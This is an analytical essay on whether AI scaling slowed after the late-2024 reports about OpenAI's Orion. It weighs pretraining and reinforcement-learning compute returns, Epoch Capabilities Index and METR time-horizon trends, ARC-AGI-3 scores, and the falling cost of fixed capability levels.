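Within one week in November 2024, several news organisations reported that the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had fallen short of the companies' hopes. People who say scaling has hit a wall still cite this episode more than any other.

NDTV's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report, cites unnamed insiders who said that OpenAI's model, internally named Orion, did poorly on coding questions it hadn't trained on. They blamed this partly on a shortage of code to train on. They considered Orion a smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. Google's next Gemini was also below internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous Opus, but not by as much as it should have been, given its size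 and cost.

The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, quotes a report in The Information that Orion's improvement was "far smaller" than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4. It also repeats Sutskever's statement to Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and adds that his company stood to gain from this view because it had far less money than its rivals. Platformer covered the story under the title *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the same week that scaling laws were "not laws of the universe" but that he would bet on them continuing.

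OpenAI released Orion on 27 February 2025 as GPT-4.5. According to the technical notes *GPT 4.5*, the model cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token. In April OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers, because the newer GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many tasks and much cheaper. GPT-5 followed in August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, though OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

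These events fit three explanations. The scaling law may have failed, so that ten times the compute no longer reduced the loss as predicted. Or the law may have held, but customers saw too little improvement for the price. Or reasoning training may have offered more improvement for each extra dollar, giving OpenAI a good reason to spend there first. The second and third explanations can both be true.

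### Whether GPT-4.5 fell below the trend

Comparing Orion's improvement over GPT-4 with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was misleading, because Orion, released as GPT-4.5, had a smaller increase in compute. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered generation, but GPT-4.5 used only about 10 times as much as GPT-4. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, a hundredfold increase removes 51% of the reducible loss and a tenfold increase removes 30%. A tenfold increase is half a generation on a logarithmic scale, as the name GPT-4.5 suggests. Bloomberg's comparison with GPT-3.5 is harder to adjust for compute because OpenAI never published how much that model used.

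*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tests whether GPT-4.5 fits the earlier trend of benchmark scores rising with pretraining compute. It estimates that trend from the eight text-only Llama 3 models, which have 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and which Meta released within eight months in 2024. It then extrapolates from GPT-4 to a model with ten times the compute, and finds that GPT-4.5 scores on or above the resulting line.

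This is good evidence against a collapse in returns, but not proof that the law held. The line comes from another company's models, which differ in their later training. It also describes the effect of compute alone, while OpenAI had two years to improve its methods between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. If methods improved threefold a year, effective compute should have grown about ninetyfold, and a model that only matched the compute line would be a disappointment. GPT-4.5's loss would settle whether the law held, but OpenAI has not published it.

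OpenAI's own benchmark results show both the gain from pretraining and why it failed to impress. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%. But o3-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model released four weeks before GPT-4.5, scored 87.3%. Its output cost $4.40 per million tokens, compared with $150 for GPT-4.5, so even if o3-mini wrote ten times as many tokens, its output would have cost about a third as much.

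### How a transformer learns to reason at length

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical round of reasoning training. The model receives 48 mathematics problems and writes 16 attempts at each. The training procedure then compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

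Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. The procedure makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely, without anyone having to mark the individual steps. Over thousands of problems, habits that occur more often in successful attempts, such as checking a result, become more common.

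If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A laboratory therefore needs a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time. As the model improves, old problems become too easy. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they dropped any problem the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

Longer inference helps because a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can't complete a calculation that needs more steps than those layers can carry out. If the model writes down an intermediate result, later passes can access it through attention and continue from it.

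A company can also spend inference compute on several separate attempts at the same problem. If the attempts are independent and each has a 20% chance of being right, the chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. The extra attempts help the user only if something can pick out a right answer, such as a test suite for a computer program.

Reasoning models don't need a new architecture. DeepSeek produced its reasoning model R1-Zero by training V3, a transformer, for a further 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of V3's pretraining compute. Reasoning models therefore support the view that progress continued after 2024 by means other than larger pretraining runs, but they don't show that the field has moved beyond the transformer.

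### Where "ten times the pretraining compute" comes from

In August 2025 Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measured that improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models to their pretraining compute, then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The result was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Mathematics tests and a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave values between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

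Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so the Claude models also allow a rough split of the gain between training and thinking time. The two contributed about equally. Their effects multiply, so if the total gain were tenfold, each alone would give a little over threefold. Even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of the gain attributed to training may come from inference.

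The estimate has other weaknesses. Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. The curve also doesn't account for improvements in pretraining methods between one GPT model and the next, which can make reasoning look less valuable than it is. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning barely helped with writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken. A forecaster who applies the factor of 10 to every task will overestimate the gain on tasks like these.

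### Why OpenAI trained a smaller model next

Before reasoning models, Epoch AI says, companies typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which covers everything after it. In its example, a company spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, compared with $4 million for tripling post-training. Epoch AI judges that after September 2024, tripling post-training was about as useful as tripling pretraining, or more so. The return on the next dollar was therefore about 100 times higher in post-training. A company in that position would shift spending to post-training even if the scaling law for pretraining held perfectly.

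OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or to a model of similar size. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and enough problems to train the model on. Each experiment on a large model takes longer and costs more, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and that from OpenAI's point of view this was "a big disaster".

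Based on press projections, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments, which don't count towards the training compute of any released model, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. So GPT-5's final training run could shrink while OpenAI's total use of compute grew.

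This advantage couldn't last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and tripling it would then take as much compute as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected the next GPT to use more training compute again.

### Reinforcement learning has a ceiling, but the ceiling moves

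Khatri and colleagues ran the first large study of how performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems as a test and fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

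Their best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61 and a B of about 2. A model has made half the possible gain when its compute reaches C_mid. With that B, doubling the compute takes it to 80%, and quadrupling it takes it to 94%. Returns therefore fall much faster than in the power laws for pretraining, where each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the reducible loss.

But the curve describes one model training repeatedly on one set of problems, and both can change. When Khatri and colleagues computed the network's last layer at higher precision, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised it. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and passed the small model's best results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Some small changes mattered less once the team had combined the best choices, and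 repeated runs differed by about 0.02, so the reported gains in the ceiling can't all be counted as separate improvements.

The forecasts were accurate over a small increase in compute. In the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted the next 50,000, which is only a doubling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that predictions are reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. Neither result supports a forecast at a hundred times the compute.

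Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) claims "long, log-linear performance improvement", meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Meta claims the same for Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, and says accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks outside the training set. These results could still have a ceiling, because the middle of an S-shaped curve looks straight on a logarithmic axis. How long it looks straight depends on the curve's steepness, B. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81^(1/B) times the compute, which is 9 times when B is 2 and about 6,600 times when B is 0.5. A company can also prolong the rise by continuing to add new problems.

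Pretraining also seems to make reinforcement learning more productive. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study the whole training process with little compute. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning to train them on puzzles with one correct solution. Models with more pretraining started this last stage at a higher level and improved more for the same increase in reinforcement-learning compute. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

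Shen and colleagues found the same link with pretraining in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they trained on mathematics. The models are much smaller than commercial ones, so the shares won't carry over. If the direction of the effect carries over, a company that has already done a lot of reasoning training will have a new reason to pretrain a better model.

They also measured how often at least one of 16 attempts at a puzzle succeeded. Reinforcement learning barely improved this rate in the larger models, although it greatly improved the success rate of a single attempt. Much of its effect was to make the models more reliable at puzzles they could already solve occasionally. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it sometimes made wrong ones more likely. Meta reports gains on both measures for Muse Spark, but reports the 16-attempt gains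 only on training problems.

### Ord's objection: paying again for every answer

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), argues that reasoning training has delivered large gains for little compute, but that this period is nearly over. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, 100 times more inference compute raises the score on AIME from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more reinforcement-learning compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is half as steep, so Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% by training would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 is consistent with this, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

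He then converts the result into an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. Earlier estimates suggest that 1,000 times more inference compute improves a model about as much as 100 times more training compute, which is one GPT generation. Reinforcement learning compute has to grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute for the same gain, so one generation's improvement would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

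Companies could afford the first increases in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. In Ord's example, o1's reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, and o3's, which is ten times larger, adds 10%. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5. Ord thinks that longer inference is then the only way left to scale. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for longer inference with every answer.

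Ord's figures don't make the move to reasoning training a mistake. On his numbers, a threefold increase in pretraining is worth as much as a 27-fold increase in reinforcement learning, while Epoch AI had judged threefold increases in the two about equal. Suppose the gains simply add up:

gain = a × log(pretraining compute) + b × log(reinforcement-learning compute)

For a fixed total of compute, the best ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining is b/a. This ratio is 1 by Epoch AI's judgement and one third by Ord's figures. Companies that were spending 1% on reinforcement learning were far below both, so they had good reason to shift compute towards it even if Ord is right. Once they reach the best ratio, they should scale up both stages together. Ord's pessimism therefore also depends on his premise that pretraining has stopped scaling.

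Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that many gains from reinforcement learning come through longer outputs, and that extra inference is often the cheaper way to solve a task a model can already solve. It disputes Ord's estimate of how steeply performance rises with training compute. Ord read the slope from a few points on OpenAI's o1 charts, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from their compute axes. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, performance rose more than twice as steeply with the best recipe as with GRPO, a widely used one. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for the same gain, so Ord's 10,000-fold increase would become 100-fold. However, Khatri and colleagues' runs were much smaller, and outsiders don't know which recipe OpenAI used.

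Epoch AI also argues that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Each GPT-5.2 token had a higher price, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. That rate is about fivefold over a full year, the lower end of Epoch AI's range. The fall may slow, because small models that imitate larger ones tend to be brittle, and a model can probably become too small to do complicated work.

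Ord and Epoch AI are partly answering different questions. Someone who wants a capability on the day it first appears pays the high price Ord describes, while someone who can wait two years pays a small fraction of it. The initial price is the important one for forecasting the best models, and the relevant comparison is with the cost of having a person do the work.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that a model's bill can rise simply because it is doing a larger task, just as a person's day of work costs more than an hour. A related Redwood analysis estimates that, on tasks of the length at which they succeed half the time, the best models cost about 3% of what a person would, and that this share hasn't risen as those tasks have grown longer. At 50% reliability a user needs two attempts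 on average, which raises the cost to 6%, plus the cost of checking which attempt worked. Checking could be expensive for some kinds of work, but the figures give little support to the idea that inference bills have already made progress unaffordable.

### Whether pretraining grew again

A month after Ord wrote that pretraining had stalled, Google released Gemini 3. Kellogg (2025) reproduces a post in which Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, attributed the model's success to better pretraining and post-training. Vinyals called the improvement over Gemini 2.5 "as big as we've ever seen" and saw "no walls in sight". He was promoting his company's product. He also didn't say how much of the improvement in pretraining came from more compute, and it could equally have come from better data or methods.

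Kellogg infers that Gemini 3 is much larger than its predecessor because it did very well on a test of factual knowledge, on which larger open-weight models tend to be more accurate. This is a reasonable guess about the number of parameters, but if the model is a mixture of experts, we couldn't work out how much compute its training took even if we knew its size.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose no more than Google does. Anthropic has not published the size or training compute of its Claude Mythos models, and OpenAI has not published either figure for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 has therefore not been publicly tested. High benchmark scores wouldn't confirm it, because reasoning training and better data also raise scores.

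DeepSeek publishes enough to estimate its training compute. It trained V3, released in December 2024, with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V4-Pro took about 10²⁵, or three times as much. So at least one major developer returned to larger pretraining runs, but its compute grew more slowly than the fivefold a year that Epoch AI finds for the most compute-intensive models. The publication Transformer calculates that a GPT-5 on the old GPT pattern would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP, about a hundred times what V4-Pro used.

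### The signs to look for

| What to observe | The scaling law has failed | The gain isn't worth the price | Another use of compute pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in a large run, compared with a forecast from small runs | Worse than forecast, by a growing margin | As forecast | As forecast |
| The large model's reception | Hardly better than the smaller one, even on a wide range of tests | Better, but customers choose something cheaper | Loses to a smaller model with more reasoning training |
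| The company's total spending on compute | Levels off | Levels off | Keeps rising |
| Pretraining runs once reasoning training costs as much | Stay the same size | Grow only as chips get cheaper | Grow again |

The evidence from 2025 fits the last column best, with some support for the middle one, since customers had little reason to pay GPT-4.5's price. The first row would be the most informative, but companies keep that information private. Total spending is easier to track but can mislead, because a company may keep building data centres for years after its researchers start to doubt the returns.

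The people who said in November 2024 that scaling had hit a wall treated one generation of unfinished models as a trend. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, a blog post written soon after GPT-5's launch, describes a similar mistake in Washington, where people took the botched release as a sign that AI would not improve much more, even though the model's reasoning versions were the best of their kind and use of OpenAI's products had gone up. Model names make this mistake easier. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably began GPT-4.5 as an attempt at GPT-5, and if OpenAI had released it under that name, it would have looked like a much bigger failure.

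A single model can disappoint because its training data lacked code or because its maker rushed the post-training. To find a trend, a forecaster needs several models from more than one company and an estimate of the compute used for each. It also helps to look at what else each company is releasing at the time. For example, o1-preview had already been public for two months when the reports about Orion came out.

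## Test whether capability gains slowed in 2025 and 2026

GPT-4.5 is only one model, so it can't show whether the best models as a group improved more slowly in 2025 and 2026 than before. Two measures go back far enough to compare. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model, and METR's time horizon measures the length of task a model can complete. Progress sped up in 2024 on both measures, and neither shows a slowdown since. This is good evidence against a plateau but much weaker evidence about the returns to scale, because neither measure accounts for how much compute or ingenuity went into each model.

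### One score from many benchmarks

According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, the best models typically get nearly everything right on a benchmark within one to three years, so a single benchmark is a poor record of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links old benchmarks to new ones through models tested on both. If several models score 90% on one test and 30% on another, the second must be harder, and their scores show by how much. Epoch AI describes a version of the index built from 41 benchmarks, while Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, says it now uses more than 50.

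For each benchmark, an S-shaped curve relates capability to score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. With a at 0.2, a model 10 points below the benchmark's difficulty scores 12%, and one 10 points above it scores 88%. If the best models gain 15 points a year, their scores rise from 12% to 88% in 16 months, or in 8 months if a is 0.4. So scores on one test can barely move, then shoot up, then flatten, while capability rises steadily. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test whose questions are all about equally hard can only measure differences between models near that level.

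The scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it recalculates the other models' scores as new results arrive. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in one edition and 122 in a later one. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Stretching the top of the scale could turn a steady rise into an acceleration, so a second measure that works differently is useful.

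A single number also does not show differences between skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score nearly perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on doctoral-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

### What the index shows

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two joined straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the slope rises from 8.3 points a year to 15.5 on 8 April 2024. The 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points a year before the change and 13 to 18 after it. Progress therefore almost certainly sped up, though by anything from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The date is also uncertain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

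The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning training. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Epoch AI's scores give some support to the impression that progress slowed in 2025. OpenAI's models gained 7 points in the three months between o1-preview and o1 at the end of 2024, then took almost eight months to gain the next 8, from o1 to GPT-5. That rate, about 12 points a year, was slower than the one just before it but still faster than the pace before 2024. Progress then sped up again. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points more than GPT-5 had thirteen months earlier, or about 16 points a year. Many of these scores are uncertain by about three points in either direction, so rates over such short periods are rough.

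The newest figure, from Globaia using Epoch AI's data, is higher still, at 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is a rise of about 19 points a year since GPT-5, but the rate depends on one model, and the next recalculation could lower it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence that progress sped up after 2023 in three of the four series it compares: the index, METR's horizons, and a set of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth, WeirdML, tests models on unusual machine-learning problems and doesn't show strong evidence of a speed-up.

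### How METR measures task length

METR gives the same software tasks to skilled people and to AI models and times the people. For each model, it then fits another S-shaped curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. A horizon of five hours means the model has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person five hours. The model itself may take much more or less time.

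METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. The horizon grows eightfold a year if it doubles every four months, and sixteenfold if it doubles every three.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. If the model were equally likely to fail at every step, as the simple compounding formula assumes, its 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times its 50% horizon, or 93 minutes. The reported figure is less than a third of that, probably because some short tasks are hard for the model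 for reasons unrelated to length.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. Fithian dropped that assumption, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks, and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

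Models had mostly crossed the easy stretch by the end of 2024, so this does not explain away the acceleration that followed. In the data that Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5 minutes in March 2023, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 30 minutes. Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes thirteen months later. The horizon therefore doubled every four months between those last two models, all on the harder stretch.

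The times humans take to complete tasks are also uncertain, but METR averages the successful attempts at each task and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

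The larger problem in 2026 was that METR had too few long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls forecasting in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released within weeks, already had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributes the wide interval to a nearly exhausted task set, with few long tasks and often only guesses of how long those take humans. The next record, about 17 hours in April, exceeded the 16-hour limit above which METR calls its measurements unreliable. So from the spring of 2026, the original plot couldn't have shown whether progress was slowing or accelerating further.

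METR published a replacement on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) judge that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, mainly those whose results a computer can check.

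### ARC-AGI-3: a fast rise and a trap

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the release. These later scores undercut any claim that the 0.5% result proved such models can't handle new situations.

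The foundation's page *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also gives a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same day. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The foundation got 62.7% with the standard harness it uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with one that includes features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. Both results are real, but a chart that rises from 0.5% to 99.9% over six months would overstate the progress in models, because 37 points of that rise come from the harness.

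Even the like-for-like rise overstates how much capability grew. Under the index's formula, a test would need a steepness of about 0.8 for scores to rise from 0.5% to 62.7% while the frontier gained about 7 points. That is twice the steepness of the steeper of the two examples above. Either ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually steep test, or companies worked on this kind of puzzle after the foundation published it. In both cases, the index is a better guide to the general pace of progress.

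### A view from inside one company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes the strongest claim that progress has accelerated since October 2025. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, its models gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year since then, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

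Part of this may be Anthropic catching up with other companies. When METR added those companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. That figure would be more accurate if Anthropic had been behind the frontier in 2025, but too low if the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

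The result depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR judges that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3, which would still be a speedup, or by a factor of 3.

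### Why rising scores don't settle the returns to scale

Suppose the frontier gains 14 index points a year while training compute grows fivefold. If compute deserves all the credit, the return is

14 / log₁₀ 5 = 14 / 0.70 = 20 points per tenfold increase in compute.

If better methods contribute a further threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and the return is

14 / log₁₀ 15 = 14 / 1.18 = 12 points per tenfold increase in effective compute.

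The rise in scores is the same in both cases. The table adds a third case, in which methods improve tenfold a year.

| Yearly gain from methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Points per tenfold increase in effective compute | Points a year due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | 20 | 14 |
| 3 times | 15 times | 12 | 8 |
| 10 times | 50 times | 8 | 6 |

The index can therefore rise steadily while returns fall. If methods improve threefold one year and tenfold the next, and the index gains 14 points in both, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about a third fewer points in the second year than in the first. Returns could also rise without changing the trend if methods improved more slowly.

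Some estimates of training compute are available up to 2025, and they help narrow the possibilities. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-5 at about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though GPT-5's true figure could be three times higher or lower. Compute roughly tripled between the two models, and the index rose by 24 points. If compute explained the whole rise, each tenfold increase would add 49 points. That is very hard to believe, because Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was trained with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly eight times as much as GPT-5, and scored 147, three points lower.

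Meta's Llama 3.1 models give a cleaner estimate because they share a recipe and were trained on about the same amount of text. The 405-billion-parameter model took about 50 times as much compute to train as the 8-billion-parameter one, and it scores 127.7 on the index against 115.5. That is a gain of about 7 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, compute growing fivefold a year would add 5 points a year, about a third of what frontier models gained.

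The family's three models, all from 2024, can't settle whether returns to scaling are falling. The step from 8 to 70 billion parameters brought 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the step from 70 to 405 billion brought fewer than 4. That drop fits the falling returns that sceptics describe, but Epoch AI's intervals are wide enough to fit constant returns too. A constant return of 7 points per tenfold increase would put the 70-billion model at 122, well inside its interval of 114 to 128.

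Outsiders can only guess how much compute went into the closed frontier models of 2026, so they can't tell how much of the latest gains came from compute and how much from methods. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* had already mentioned in its discussion that compute data were scarce for recent closed models.

Indirect evidence suggests that better methods, rather than faster growth in compute, caused the recent speed-up. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that compute and time horizons used to grow at about the same rate, three- to fourfold a year, and that horizons then grew faster in 2024 and 2025 without a faster rise in compute costs. The gain must have come from using compute better, for example in reasoning training. Its author guessed that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, but the index shows no slowdown so far. METR is also confident that faster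 growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, and it roughly guesses that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in research.

Others give more weight to resources. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* (2026) shows that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew faster in 2025 than in 2024 and faster still in 2026, which gives them more money for compute. If one unusually large increase in compute also caused the jump at Claude Mythos, progress should slow once compute returns to its trend.

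*My picture of the present in AI* gives an informal guess that better algorithms account for 60% to 80% of overall progress. The lower end is more plausible. With compute growing fivefold a year, a 60% share implies that methods improve about elevenfold a year, close to Anson Ho's guess of tenfold. An 80% share would require a more than 600-fold improvement a year, far beyond any published estimate.

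### What a given level of capability costs

Charts of the best scores usually leave out the price. In a separate paper, *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI gave the same range in its reply to Ord. Over the same period, the cost of running the benchmarks on the newest frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

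Suppose the best model today costs $1,000 to run through a benchmark. A year from now, a customer could match its score for $100 to $200, while the new best model would cost $3,000 to $18,000 to run. The new best model would then cost 15 to 180 times as much to run as one that matches today's best. Part of the rise in top scores therefore comes from longer answers and larger models, which cost more to run. A second chart, of the best score available for a fixed sum, would show how much progress reaches people whose budgets don't grow.

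The extra capability may be worth its high price. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agent work a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000. The people who know the models best evidently want more of this work, though they don't pay for it themselves, and list prices are higher than OpenAI's computing costs.

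### Whether the gains carry over to real work

The sceptics' best argument is that most people saw little of the progress made in 2025. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) repeats a report that improvements in OpenAI's models hardly mattered to the average ChatGPT user, whose questions the older models could already answer. METR's time horizon grew fourfold that year, from 41 minutes for o1 to 2 hours and 53 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the gain was mostly in coding agents, which few people use.

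Naam's objection is harder to answer because it concerns the coding and research work at which these models are supposed to be best. He uses OpenAI's and Google's published records of how often their own agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. He estimates the agents' 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Predictions based on the capabilities index and METR's plot were 41 and 33 times longer. METR had expected a gap of about tenfold, because an expert in a particular field often works much faster than the generally skilled programmers who set its times. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

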